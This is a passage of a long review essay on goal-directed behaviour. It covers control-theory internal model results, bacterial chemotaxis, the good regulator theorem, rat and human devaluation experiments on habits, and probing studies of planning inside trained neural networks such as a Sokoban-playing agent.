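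For constant disturbances, that part is an integrator like the running total. If the outside temperature instead fell by 1 degree every hour, the heater's power would have to rise by 1 unit every hour, and a controller that adds half the error would need a permanent error of 2 degrees to keep up. A second running total, which adds up the first, could remove that error. To cancel the daily rise and fall of the temperature exactly, a controller needs a part that can oscillate with a period of 24 hours. Sontag's *Adaptation and Regulation with Signal Detection Implies Internal Model* mentions the body's daily clocks as possible internal models of day and night.

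*The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory* (Wonham, 2018) restates the argument in terms of systems with finitely many states, which makes the reason easier to see. Wonham assumes that outside events affect the controller only when the regulated quantity is off target. So while regulation is perfect, the controller receives no information about the disturbance but must still cancel it, which it can do only by producing the cancelling signal itself. Wonham compares this to Mark Twain's training as a river pilot, when his teacher told him to steer by the shape of the river in his head and ignore the one before his eyes.

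The condition about changing properties matters because without it a system could regulate perfectly without ever measuring its error. Suppose a heater measures the outdoor temperature, *O*, and always supplies 20 − *O* units. It keeps the room at exactly 20 degrees without measuring the room's temperature. But if someone opens a window and the room starts to lose 2 units per degree, the heater still supplies 30 units when it is −10 outside, and the room settles at 5 degrees. The integral controller would raise the power to 60 units and bring the room back to 20.

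Sontag points out that some extra condition is necessary, since a system whose output is zero whatever happens to it contains no model of anything. A cellar too deep for the weather to affect would be an example. His own theorem replaces the condition about changing properties with a detection condition, which requires the regulated quantity to react to a sudden disturbance before it recovers. He thinks this suits biology better, because cells often need to detect a change and then return to normal, whereas a car's suspension would ideally keep passengers from feeling a bump at all.

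The principle supports the idea that goals require a difference-reducing process, but only for exact regulation against a specified class of disturbances. In the example, a gain of 99 keeps the room within 0.3 degrees of its target without a running total, and thick walls might keep it almost as steady with no feedback. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) sets out the assumptions behind the general versions of the theorem. One is that the system reaches its target from every starting state and stays there. Another is that neither the controller nor the thing it controls affects the source of the disturbances. That is reasonable for a heater and the weather, but much less so for a cat chasing a mouse, because the mouse reacts to the cat.

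The principle also doesn't settle whether the target has a state of its own. Sontag treats the target as zero throughout, and notes that this is only a convention, since subtracting any fixed target from the measured quantity makes the target zero. The proof starts from the error, with the subtraction already done, so it applies equally to a controller whose target is set by a dial and to one whose target is a fixed property of its parts.

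Delays like the one that forces Minsky's Joan to plan her reach for the telephone lead to another argument for an inner model. *Delayed Feedback Control Requires an Internal Forward Model* (2009) proves that, under certain conditions, a controller that receives its information late can be optimal only if it contains a forward model, which predicts how the thing it controls behaves. In Joan's case, this would be a model of her arm, not of outside conditions such as the weather. But this too is a condition for the best possible control, so the proof doesn't establish that Joan needs a model to reach the telephone less than optimally.

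### Perfect adaptation in a bacterium

The bacterium *Escherichia coli* has receptors that detect food, and their activity influences how often it changes direction as it swims. When the concentration of an attractive chemical suddenly rises, the activity drops, then returns to its earlier level although the chemical is still there. Biologists call this perfect adaptation. Uri Alon and colleagues reported in 1999 that the adaptation remains precise even when the amounts of the proteins involved change greatly.

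In *Robust perfect adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis through integral feedback control*, Yi, Huang and colleagues (2000) proposed that the cell achieves robust perfect adaptation by integral control. They analysed Naama Barkai and Stanislas Leibler's model of chemotaxis (movement guided by chemicals) and showed that integral control follows from the model's structure. They also argued that robust perfect adaptation requires some form of integral control, so other cells with this ability should have it too.

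The model relies on two enzymes that work against each other. One, called CheR, attaches small chemical tags to the receptors, and the tags make the receptors more active. The other, CheB, removes tags, but only from active receptors. In a simplified version, CheR adds tags at a constant rate *r*, and CheB removes them at a rate *b* for each active receptor. If *A* receptors are active, the total number of tags *M* changes at the rate

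d*M*/d*t* = *r* − *bA*.

The number of tags is steady only when *A* = *r*/*b*, so the steady level of activity doesn't depend on the amount of attractant. Suppose CheR adds 100 tags a second, while CheB removes one tag a second for every ten active receptors. The number of tags is then steady when 1,000 receptors are active. If more attractant switches off 400 of them, CheB removes only 60 tags a second while CheR still adds 100. Tags accumulate and make receptors more active, until 1,000 are active again.

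The number of tags is therefore a running total of the error, like the heater's power. But the comparison is just the balance between the two enzymes, and no molecule counts the active receptors and compares the result with 1,000. The running total is also spread across the cell's receptors, since each carries its own tags. Experiments indicate that an enzyme attached to one receptor works on a neighbourhood of five to seven receptor pairs (Hansen, Endres and Wingreen, 2008, *Chemotaxis in Escherichia coli*).

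Sontag analyses a different model of the same bacterium, in which the running total is harder to find. The model tracks the concentration of receptors that have bound the chemical and the concentration of those that haven't. Only the sum of the two concentrations accumulates the error. The target activity is also a sum, of the constant rates at which the two kinds of receptor appear. A biologist looking for a single substance that carried either the error or the target would not find one.

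The argument of Yi and colleagues shows that a mechanism is necessary, but not that an explicit goal is. The target in the first model could be called explicit, because in the simplified equation a change in *r* alone moves the resting activity to a new level and changes little else. A change in *b* also moves the level, but it makes the cell adapt faster or slower too. The chemistry therefore determines how neatly an experimenter can adjust the target, but adaptation is perfect in either case because the accumulation still works.

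The loop's target is also only the resting activity of the bacterium's receptors, while most people would probably say the bacterium's goal is to reach food. Returning to resting activity helps the bacterium find food by keeping it sensitive to further changes, but the equation doesn't specify food or a place to swim to.

Later work extended the result to other biochemical networks. In *Robust Perfect Adaptation in Biomolecular Reaction Networks*, Xiao and Doyle describe it as well known that a large class of nonlinear systems show robust perfect adaptation if and only if they have integral feedback. A single molecule can provide this feedback if its production depends on the regulated output and it breaks down at a constant rate, however much of it there is. According to *A biomolecular proportional integral controller based on feedback regulations of protein level and activity*, the rate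 can be constant when the enzymes that break the molecule down are working at full capacity.

If they are not at full capacity, more of the molecule disappears when there is more of it, and the running total leaks. Suppose the room's controller leaks too, so that each hour it adds half the error to its total but also loses 1 percent of that total. It settles when 0.5*e* = 0.01*u*. When it is −10 outside, the heater's power *u* is 30 − *e*, so the error is about 0.6 degrees. The regulation is no longer perfect, but few people would notice the difference.

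*Evolutionary Stability of Small Molecular Regulatory Networks That Exhibit Near-Perfect Adaptation* (2023) suggests that perfect adaptation may be extremely rare, and that near-perfect adaptation might be good enough for a living cell. This seriously limits any argument that infers integral control from a cell's survival. The theorems are about exact regulation, and a cell that gets within a few percent of its resting level might do so by other means, such as a strong proportional response. Showing that a particular cell uses integral control requires studying that cell.

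### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby made an older and better-known claim about inner models than the internal model principle. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970), they tried to show that anyone who designs a regulator must build a model of the system. They thought this implied that the brain, if it is a successful and efficient regulator, must learn by forming models of its surroundings.

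Their theorem involves a regulator, the rest of the system, and an outcome that depends on both. They measure success by the entropy of the outcomes, which is higher the more widely the outcomes are scattered and zero if the outcome is always the same. A regulator is optimal if it makes this entropy as low as possible. They prove that the simplest optimal regulator always responds to a given state of the system in the same way, so its actions are a function of the system's states.

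To prove this, suppose that an optimal regulator sometimes takes one action and sometimes another in the same state of the system, and that the two actions lead to different outcomes. It could then make the outcomes less scattered by more often taking the action whose outcome is already more common overall. That is impossible if the regulator is already optimal, so all the actions it takes in a given state must lead to the same outcome. It can therefore use the same one every time without changing the outcome, which makes its action a function of the system's state.

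Conant and Ashby concede that their theorem does not cover every good regulator. A controller for a house with two identical heaters could toss a coin to decide which one to use. It would regulate the temperature as well as any other controller, but its actions would not be a function of the weather. Conant and Ashby would call this controller unnecessarily complex. That is reasonable, but then they should have claimed in their title only that the simplest good regulators are models.

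The more damaging criticism is about Conant and Ashby's definition of a "model". Richens, Abel and colleagues point out in *General agents contain world models* (2025) that the function could assign the same action to every state. A heater in a perfectly insulated room could be optimal while doing the same thing whatever the weather, and it would be strange to say that it contained a model of the weather. Conant and Ashby knew that definitions of a model vary enormously, and remarked that one could make practically any assertion true by changing the definition. They believed their own was worth singling out, but it is too weak to support conclusions about the brain.

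The theorem is even less informative about goals. Conant and Ashby first describe regulation as keeping events within a set of good ones, but the entropy in their proof doesn't depend on which outcomes are good. A system that reliably kept the room at 35 degrees would do just as well by this measure as one that kept it at 20.

They also thought regulation by error was a poor method. A centre in a cow's brain makes the body produce more heat, but only after the blood has cooled. If icy air blows past the cow, its skin detects the cold and its blood gets warmer without cooling first. In their view, higher animals rely increasingly on signals about the causes of errors, and correct errors only as a backup. This doesn't contradict the internal model principle, because integral control removes the lasting error but not the initial one. It does suggest that a process that reduces only present differences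 poorly describes how a cow stays warm. The broader version of Minsky's view, which includes predicted differences, describes it better.

### Beliefs that an observer attributes

In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) try to defend the old slogan by redefining what it means to have a model. They start with an agent and its surroundings, which both change step by step, and count some of their combined states as good. The agent is a good regulator if there is some set of good states that the pair never leaves once inside it. The good states can concern the surroundings, as with a thermostat, or the agent itself, as when an animal keeps its body temperature steady.

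An observer can then interpret each inner state of the agent as a belief that the surroundings are in one of the states that go with it in the collection. Suppose a thermostat keeps a room between 19 and 21 degrees by turning the heater on whenever the room is below 20 and off otherwise. When the heater is on, the observer can interpret the thermostat as believing that the room is between 19 and 20 degrees. When the heater is off, she can interpret it as believing that the room is between 20 and 21.

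Virgo and colleagues prove that these beliefs change sensibly. After each action and sensor reading, the new belief includes every state of the surroundings that the old belief, the action and the reading leave open. This follows because the pair never leaves the collection. So every good regulator, in their sense, has a model that an observer can attribute to it.

Virgo and colleagues admit that the model may be trivial. A doorstop that holds a door open is a good regulator by their definition. Since it has only one inner state, the observer must always attribute the same belief to it, that things are in one of the conditions in which the doorstop works. A detective whose beliefs change with each clue is at the other extreme. They expect most interesting systems to fall in between, but they don't yet have a measure of how trivial a model is.

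This theorem is more careful than Conant and Ashby's, and it explains how simple robots can succeed with no apparent model. But the doorstop example shows that having a model in this sense is not evidence of a difference-reducing process. The observer also supplies the goal. Virgo and colleagues compare the set of good states to a designer's specification, or to a biologist's hypothesis about an animal's evolutionary history, and accept that another observer might attribute a different goal to the same system. This places them close to Dennett, and they agree with him that the patterns that make an interpretation possible are real.

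### What an agent with many goals must know

All these results concern systems that keep to one target. Richens and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, ask what an agent must contain if it can pursue many different goals. They assume an environment with a finite number of states, in which the agent can get from any state to any other. Each action takes the agent from one state to another with a fixed probability, and the agent can see the whole current state.

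A goal in the theorem is a sequence of subgoals, such as cleaning the kitchen and then returning to the charging point, or a choice between several such sequences. A goal's depth is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. The agent receives a goal and chooses its actions based on that goal and everything that has happened so far. For every goal up to depth *n*, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is its failure rate.

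Richens and colleagues prove that anyone who knows how such an agent would act can work out how its surroundings behave. If *P* is the probability that an action leads from one particular state to another, the estimate will be wrong by at most

√[ 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ].

For a probability of 0.7 and a failure rate of 10 percent, the error is at most about 0.07 if the agent can handle goals of depth 101, and 0.007 at depth 10,001. Even an agent that fails most of the time must have an accurate model if it can handle deep enough goals.

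The method offers the agent choices between goals. Suppose a sticky door opens on 70 percent of a robot's pushes. An experimenter has the robot choose between getting at most *r* openings in ten pushes and getting more than *r*. If *r* is 6, the chance of more than six openings is about 65 percent, so a perfect agent chooses that goal. If *r* is 7, the chance of at most seven openings is about 62 percent, so the agent switches to that goal. The experimenter can infer from this switch that the door opens about seven times in ten, without ever touching it herself.

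The theorem requires goals with more than one step. Richens and colleagues also prove that nothing about the probabilities can be recovered from an agent that is only good at goals it must achieve with its next action. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work. In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, they trained agents that failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions. The method still recovered a model with a low average error, and the error fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

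The result is meant as an answer to Brooks, who argued that intelligent behaviour needs no inner model because the world is its own best model. It is a good answer if the aim is a robot that can do almost anything, but it doesn't count against Mataric's wall-following robot, which has one job and can't accept a new goal.

"Contain" also has a weak meaning here. A table with a row for each combination of goal and history would satisfy the theorem if it listed good enough actions. An experimenter could extract the probabilities by looking up the right rows, even though the table had no separate record of what each action does. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they have proved only that the agent's choices encode a model, not that the agent uses one to plan. They also note that their proof assumes the agent can see everything relevant. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under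 Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) addresses that restriction.

The theorem assumes that the agent is given each goal, so it does not show that a capable agent must represent its goals. Richens and colleagues explain that planning uses a model and a goal to work out what to do, while other methods infer the goal from behaviour and a model. Their method infers the model from behaviour and known goals. An experimenter who didn't know what the robot was trying to do could not interpret its choice about the door. The robot does have an explicit goal by the test of changing one thing alone, since a new instruction changes what it does, but that was part of the setup. A rat in a cage doesn't receive its goals as instructions, so the only way to find out whether it has a state that plays the same role is to change what it might want and see what it does.

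## Experiments that separate acting for a goal from acting by habit in animals

A professor walks up to the door he has used for years, although he knows it is closed for building work. He notices his mistake and goes in by another door. Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) use this story, which comes from Arie Kruglanski and Ewa Szumowska, to ask how habits and goals guide action. The professor shows persistence and plasticity, since he gets into the building despite an obstacle. But his first choice of door is puzzling, because if he had picked it as a way of getting in, he would have remembered that it was closed.

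A rat that has learned to press a lever for food goes back to the lever after an interruption and can press it from wherever it happens to stand. It may press because it wants food and has learned that pressing produces it, or because past rewards have tied pressing to the sight of the lever. The psychologist Edward Thorndike thought that rewards work in the second way, by strengthening the link between a situation and a response. The rat's reaction would then be learned but fixed, and the thought of food would play no part in any particular press. As long as the food is worth having and the lever works, nobody could tell which explanation is right by watching the rat.

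### Dickinson's two criteria

The psychologist Anthony Dickinson worked out how to distinguish goal-directed actions from habits. *GOALIATH* (Hommel, 2021) summarises the two criteria he published with Cecilia Heyes in 1990. The belief criterion requires evidence that the animal knows how its behaviour relates to the outcome, and the desire criterion requires evidence that it wants the outcome. In the laboratory, this means that the action must depend on both the causal link between action and outcome and the outcome's current value to the animal. An action that meets both criteria is goal-directed in the narrow sense used in research on animal cognition. Even a well-aimed action counts as a habit if it persists when the outcome has lost its value.

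### Spoiling the reward

The test of the desire criterion is outcome devaluation, which Adams and Dickinson first reported in 1981. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, describe that experiment, which had three stages:

1. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sucrose pellets.
2. Away from the lever, the rats ate pellets and received injections of lithium chloride, which made them ill. In one group the illness followed the pellets, and over several pairings these rats ate fewer and fewer of them. In the other group the pellets and the illness came at separate times.
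3. The rats went back to the lever, which no longer delivered anything.

The rats that had come to dislike the pellets pressed less than the others. Both groups had been ill, so illness alone can't explain the difference.

The lever delivers nothing in the last stage so that the rat never experiences a bad result from pressing. If pressing still produced pellets, a rat would press, get a pellet it now found disgusting, and stop. The unpleasant result could weaken the response directly, just as Thorndike's rewards strengthen it, even if the rat didn't know in advance what pressing leads to. Without pellets, the rat will press less out of disgust only if it combines two things it learned separately, that pressing produces pellets and that pellets are bad.

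Balleine and colleagues' own experiment shows how much this precaution matters. They trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in sequence for a sugar solution. Half pulled a chain and then pressed a lever, and the other half did the reverse. Eight rats received lithium chloride, which made them ill, straight after a session with the sugar. The other eight received it six hours later, too late to connect the illness with the sugar. During that session the two groups had worked at nearly the same rates, 5.8 and 5.5 responses a minute on the first action and 6.9 and 6.5 on the second.

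In the unrewarded test the next day, the rats that had fallen ill straight away performed the first action as often as the other rats, but the second action less often. When the sugar later became available again, they soon performed both actions less often. A researcher who had run only the rewarded test would have concluded that the devaluation affected the two actions equally.

### Rats that don't yet know what they dislike

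The first action more likely depended on the value of the sugar than on habit, but the rats had not yet found out that the value had changed. In a follow-up experiment, all the rats became ill immediately after the sugar, but half of them tasted it again before the test. These rats performed the first action less than rats that had tasted only water. Tasting the sugar again should not have affected a habit.

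Dickinson and Balleine call this discovery incentive learning. On their account, a single illness leaves a hidden connection between the sugar and feeling sick. The rat learns that it dislikes the sugar only when it next tastes it, and until then it keeps working for the sugar as if it still liked it. Hunger works similarly in some of their experiments. A change in a rat's hunger does not affect how hard it presses for a food until the rat has eaten that food in its new state.

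The rats performed the second action less often without tasting the reward again. Balleine and colleagues think that actions close to the reward are instead influenced by signals of the reward, which stop motivating the animal as soon as the reward has been followed by illness. Robert Rescorla found a similar immediate effect on both lever pressing and chain pulling, which led him to question whether incentive learning is always necessary. Balleine and colleagues point out that his rats could reach the food without pushing open a panel, so the actions he measured were closer to the reward than theirs. This explanation is plausible, and their two-action experiment supports it.

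These results complicate the test because a rat that keeps pressing the lever after devaluation may have a habit, or it may be acting for a goal whose value it has not updated. A drop in pressing is therefore better evidence of acting for a goal than continued pressing is of habit.

### Breaking the link between action and outcome

To test the belief criterion, an experimenter leaves the food as attractive as ever and changes whether the action makes any difference to getting it. A common measure of that difference is

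Δ*P* = *P*(food | press) − *P*(food | no press),

the chance of food in a short interval with a press minus the chance in an interval without one. Suppose a pellet follows in 5 percent of the seconds in which the rat presses, and never otherwise. Then Δ*P* is 0.05. If the experimenter now also delivers pellets in 5 percent of the seconds without a press, Δ*P* is zero. Food still follows pressing as often as it did, so the reward should go on strengthening the response in Thorndike's way. But a rat that knows what its pressing achieves has no reason to bother.

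A harsher version makes pressing prevent food that would otherwise arrive. *The three principles of action* explains that an animal acting for a goal should then stop pressing, while one acting from habit should continue. Even an animal acting from habit can eventually learn a new response to the same situation, so the useful measure is how quickly it adjusts compared with an animal trained differently.

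### When actions become habits

Dickinson and his colleagues also found that long training can turn a goal-directed action into a habit. After moderate training, rats press less for a spoiled reward. After much more training, they often press at the usual rate for a pellet they would refuse if offered it. Bouton (2021) says in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* that about 360 rewarded presses can be enough to form a habit.

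Dickinson attributed habits to the steadiness of a well-trained rat's pressing rather than to repetition itself. A rat that presses at a steady rate no longer experiences how changes in its pressing affect its supply of food. Some reward schedules make this relationship hard to detect from the start. If one press in ten earns a pellet, a rat that doubles its rate from 20 presses a minute to 40 also doubles the pellets it earns, from two a minute to four. But if a pellet becomes available after a random delay averaging 30 seconds and the next press collects it, the rat earns about 1.8 pellets a minute at 20 irregularly timed presses a minute and about 1.9 at 40, an increase of only 5 percent. Habits do develop faster on the second kind of schedule.

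Results from rats trained on the first kind of schedule fit this account. *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats* describes 44 animals that pressed a lever for alcohol. After at least 100 sessions, they still pressed much less just after having alcohol than just after having sugar. Over time, some rats became less sensitive to this difference and others became more sensitive.

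Bouton's laboratory found evidence that is harder for Dickinson to explain. Rats could earn pellets only during a 30-second tone, and only half the tones brought one. Even after 66 sessions and about 1,054 rewarded presses, the rats pressed less when the pellets had been spoiled. When the researchers made every tone bring at least one pellet but kept the number of rewarded presses the same, the rats formed a habit. In both cases the rats pressed and earned food during the tones and did neither in between, so their pressing remained correlated with their food.

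Bouton suggests that animals stop attending to what they are doing once the reward is fully predictable, and that an action done without attention is a habit. This explains the results with tones well, but not those of another experiment, in which the signal was a lever sliding into the cage. In that experiment, the rats formed habits even when the reward came only half the time. Bouton thinks the lever may have been more noticeable than the tones, but says that he and his colleagues don't completely understand the difference.

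The usual order can also be reversed. In *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, rats were insensitive to devaluation after two or eight training sessions but sensitive after 16. A new action may therefore begin without being guided by its outcome, so a rat that fails the devaluation test early in training has not necessarily lost goal-directed control of that action.

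Habits are also not permanent. A rat that has formed a habit in one box presses less in a different box, and an unexpected reward or a change of surroundings can make pressing depend on its outcome again. Bouton concludes that habit learning suppresses the animal's knowledge of the outcome without erasing it. If so, an overtrained rat is like someone with a stored goal, because it still has the information but is not using it.

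### Damage to the brain

Brain damage in rats can disrupt goal-directed control and habit separately, which would not be expected if they were only stronger and weaker forms of the same process. In 2003 Simon Killcross and Etienne Coutureau damaged either of two neighbouring parts of the frontal cortex. Rats without a working prelimbic cortex kept pressing for a devalued reward even after brief training, when healthy rats would have pressed less. After training long enough to give healthy rats a habit, rats without a working infralimbic cortex still pressed less for a devalued reward.

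The striatum, a structure deep in the brain, has a similar division. Henry Yin, who also defends the feedback account of purpose, found with Barbara Knowlton and Balleine that damage to the outer part of the striatum stopped rats from forming habits but left them able to act on what they expected. Damage to part of its inner region instead made rats insensitive both to devaluation and to changes in the link between pressing and food. According to Bouton, control shifts during training from the inner region and the prelimbic cortex to the outer region and the infralimbic cortex.

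Coutureau and Killcross also temporarily switched off the infralimbic cortex in rats that already had a habit, and the rats immediately became sensitive to the value of the reward again. The rats were tested without rewards, so they could not have relearned what pressing led to, which is strong evidence that they had kept that knowledge while acting by habit.

The lesions do not show that the brain has a separate organ for goals. Verschure, Pennartz and Pezzulo (2014), in *The why, what, where, when and how of goal-directed choice*, argue that there is no central "goal nucleus" and that needs, values, memory and action selection involve different areas working together. A lesion could abolish goal-directed control by disrupting what any one of these areas contributes.

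### The difficulty of producing habits in people

People have habits, but researchers have had great trouble producing them in the laboratory. In 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues trained 31 people to press keys for two snacks, 16 of them for one day and 15 for three. Each person then ate one of the snacks until it was no longer appealing. Those trained for one day then pressed less for that snack, while those trained for three days kept pressing for it.

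de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, tried five times to show that more training produces more habit, and failed each time. Two of the attempts used Tricomi's task. In another, students pressed a foot pedal to avoid an unpleasant shock to the wrist. A white square on the left of the screen warned of a shock to the left wrist and a square on the right warned of one to the right wrist. One group of 36 had only six practice trials, and another group of 38 had 99. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the students that no more shocks would come to it. Someone with a habit should still have pressed the pedal for that wrist, but the students with more practice were no more likely to do so.

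The failures don't show that people cannot form habits by repetition, because ninety-nine trials in one day is little practice compared with years of using the same door. In *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task*, repetition made actions feel more automatic to the participants but did not make the actions less sensitive to the outcome. One explanation the paper offers is that a measurable habit takes weeks or months to form. But *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* overstates the evidence when it says that researchers have repeatedly replicated the effect of overtraining in humans.

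Two later attempts to repeat Tricomi's result, by Eva Pool and colleagues and by Rani Gera and colleagues, also found no effect of training. Most of their participants kept pressing for the devalued snack after a single day. Both teams suggested that the task produces habits so quickly that further training adds little.

In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) propose a simpler explanation: many participants still wanted the snack. They didn't have to eat what they earned during the test, so they might have been collecting food for later or pressing out of boredom. To avoid this, the researchers used money and made one of the outcomes a loss. Of 107 people, 55 trained for one day and 52 for three. The length of training again made no difference, but this time most people adjusted to the change in value. The devaluation tended to have been less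 effective for those who persisted, often because they had misunderstood the instructions. An unplanned reanalysis of the two earlier studies found the same connection.

This is the better explanation of the earlier results. If one day of training had been enough to create strong habits, people should have persisted for money as well as for snacks. They are like the rat that has not yet tasted the sugar again, in that both seem to act from habit but may be pursuing an outcome that still looks good to them. *Kicking the habit* (2018) raised a related doubt about other human experiments. Further tests showed that people knew enough about the outcomes that this knowledge could have controlled their apparently habitual responses.

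Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) report in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* that testing people by changing the link between an action and its outcome doesn't reveal their habits either.

Another approach is to leave people no time to think. They practise one set of responses, learn a different set, and then have to respond almost at once. They often make the old response, but respond correctly when they have a little longer. The habit seems to be ready before the goal-directed response can replace it. But *Does time pressure reveal habits* (2026) reports that time pressure had different effects when the experimenters changed the correct response and when they changed the value of the outcome. The comparison is uncertain because different people did the two tasks and each task had only two responses. Anyone who pressed the wrong key at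 random therefore made the practised response, which made habits hard to distinguish from slips.

Researchers also disagree about whether people have two systems. de Wit and colleagues note that a person who fails to adjust may have a strong habit or weak control by goals, and most of these tasks measure only the balance between the two. They think weak control by goals may be the explanation for people with compulsive disorders, whom researchers had often described as having overactive habits. Hommel rejects the division into two routes. In his theory, every action comes from a single competition, which stored actions win by matching several criteria, such as hunger, a wish for approval or an experimenter's instruction. The results of the rat lesions are hard to explain with a theory that has no division of any kind, but they are compatible with two contributions to one competition. Researchers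 can't yet settle the question with behavioural tests on people.

### Whether the causal criterion asks too much

Dickinson's belief criterion excludes some behaviour that looks purposeful. In 1986 Wayne Hershberger put chicks in a runway with a food bowl that moved away at twice their speed when they approached it. When they walked away, it moved towards them at twice their speed. The chicks kept chasing the food and did not learn to get it by walking away. For Dickinson, this suggests that a chick running to food is not acting on knowledge of what its running achieves.

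The philosopher Colin Allen and the ethologist Marc Bekoff thought this inference was hasty. A chick might believe that approaching food brings it closer, which is true everywhere except in Hershberger's runway, and that belief might be very hard to revise. People also hold on to beliefs despite contrary evidence, and no one infers that they have no beliefs. Peter Carruthers has objected that the criterion requires a kind of belief that many purposeful animals don't need. A bee that wants nectar and remembers where the flowers are can fly to them without believing that flying there will cause it to get nectar.

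One reply to Allen and Bekoff is that a belief no experience can change explains the chick's behaviour no better than a fixed tendency to approach food. Critics who still attribute the belief should say what else it would lead the chick to do. The reply to Carruthers is less convincing. An experimenter could spoil the nectar away from the flowers and see whether the bee still went to them, much as one could swap the prey of the spider *Portia* during its detour. If the bee stayed at home, the value of nectar would be guiding its flight, whatever the bee knew about causes.

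But the devaluation test alone might then count too much behaviour as goal-directed. The rate of the second action in Balleine and colleagues' experiment fell at once, apparently because signals of the sugar had lost their attraction. An animal can respond to such signals without knowing what its action brings about. The causal criterion excludes these cases. It is a reasonable requirement for showing that an animal chooses an action as a means to an end, but it is too strict as a general test for having an end.

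### The outcome as an explicit goal

Devaluation comes close to a direct test of whether a goal is explicit, because it changes an animal's attitude to one outcome without changing the rest of what it has learned. In Rescorla's experiment, the clearest example, rats learned to press a lever for one reward and pull a chain for another. After he paired one reward with illness, the rats did less of the action that had earned it. He hadn't changed the lever or the chain, and neither action had led to anything unpleasant. The illness must therefore have affected the right action through some inner state that represented that particular reward.

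That state meets the definition of an explicit goal, though nobody had to find it in the brain first. Hommel warns that a goal may exist only in an observer's description, but still accepts that people have inner codes for the effects of their actions, because people start an action sooner when its expected effect matches a signal they have just seen.

The experiments give less support to Minsky's account of what the state does. The rat would stop pressing whether the illness had lowered the sugar in the rat's ranking of outcomes or removed the sugar from a target, so devaluation can't show that a difference-reducing process was at work.

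Once pressing has become a habit, changing the value of the food no longer changes the pressing, so food is at most an implicit goal of pressing. The movement is the same and still earns pellets whenever the lever works. Bouton suggests that habits are useful because they leave memory free for other things, and an animal loses little by relying on them while its surroundings stay the same. Habits can also serve an active goal. The professor's habit took him to the wrong door, but he noticed the problem because he still wanted to get into the building.

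## What has been found inside trained neural networks that pursue goals

An artificial neural network is easier to examine than a rat, because an experimenter can read everything that happens inside it and alter any part. A network consists of simple units arranged in layers, and numbers called weights determine how strongly the units affect one another. A training program starts with random weights and repeatedly adjusts them to improve the network's results, so nobody writes a goal into them. The finished network may solve puzzles or win games reliably without its designers knowing how. Mataric knew that her robot had no separate setting for following walls, because she had built the modules herself, but finding out whether a trained network has a separate setting for its goal requires an experiment.

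Training can give a network a fixed goal, as when a chess network learns to play for a win in every game. A user can also give a language model a goal in a prompt, the text that the model works from, and replace it a minute later. In both cases, the goal is distinct from a plan for reaching it. An experimenter who finds a sequence of future moves inside a chess network and alters it learns something about how the network chooses moves, but not whether any inner state represents winning.

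### Behavioural tests, probes and interventions

Behavioural tests of goal-directedness look only at what a system does. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Garbacea and colleagues (2025) asked language models to build a tower of 15 blocks that fell down when it reached a certain height. The model could then give up or start again. Minsky's agent Builder would do well on this test, although Minsky denied that it wanted a tower. Another test counted how many measurements a model took before settling on an estimate of a height. Everitt and colleagues note that language models can get stuck repeating the same output, so a high count might reflect something more like habit than deliberation.

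Mechanistic tests look inside the system, and the simplest method is probing. The experimenter runs the network on many inputs and records its activity, the numbers that its units produce. She trains a small program, the probe, to predict something from this activity, such as where the network will move next. If the probe succeeds on new inputs, the activity contains information about the next move. But the probe might be computing the move itself, so experimenters keep it simple and compare it with a probe that receives only the original input.

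Even a successful probe doesn't show that the network uses the information. A barometer predicts storms, but moving its needle doesn't prevent them. To find out, the experimenter has to change the network's activity and check whether the behaviour changes as predicted. This is the test of explicitness from the first section, which she can apply directly to a network.

### A network that plans without a built-in planner

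Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares in a grid. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. In 2019 Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced a type of network that learns the game from rewards alone. It has a memory and goes through several rounds of computation before each move, but it has no built-in planner or model of what its moves do. These networks solve more puzzles if they have extra time to compute before their first move. This suggests that they plan, but a large collection of rules of thumb could also produce the same result.

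Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for a plan inside one of these networks. Their version of the game has four boxes on an eight-by-eight grid. They guessed that the network would track two things for each square: the direction from which the player would next step onto it, if ever, and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it, if ever. Each probe received only the 32 numbers that one layer holds for one square, and had to choose between up, down, left, right and never. These probes did far better than probes that saw only the puzzle.

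Bush and colleagues drew the probes' predictions as arrows on the grid. The arrows usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. These paths grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and sometimes changed when the first route turned out to be blocked. When the researchers made the player stand still for five steps, the predictions became more accurate, as one would expect if the network used the time to improve its plan. During training, the network began to benefit reliably from extra time only once the probes could decode its plans well.

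The researchers then tried to change the plan. They built 200 puzzles in which the player could take a short or a long route to the boxes, and another 200 in which it could push one box to a target by a short or a long route. Without intervention, the network took the short route. The researchers added the pattern for "never" to the activity for squares on the short route, and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. They counted the intervention as a success only if the network then solved the puzzle by the long route. For comparison, they also tried adding random patterns of about the same size.

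| What the researchers altered | First layer | Second layer | Third layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player's route | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Player's route, random patterns | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random patterns | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random patterns worked fairly often, though their success varied widely between patterns. Presumably, disturbing the short route is sometimes enough to send the player the other way. But the patterns from the probes worked much more often in every layer, so the network's behaviour does depend on the states the probes read.

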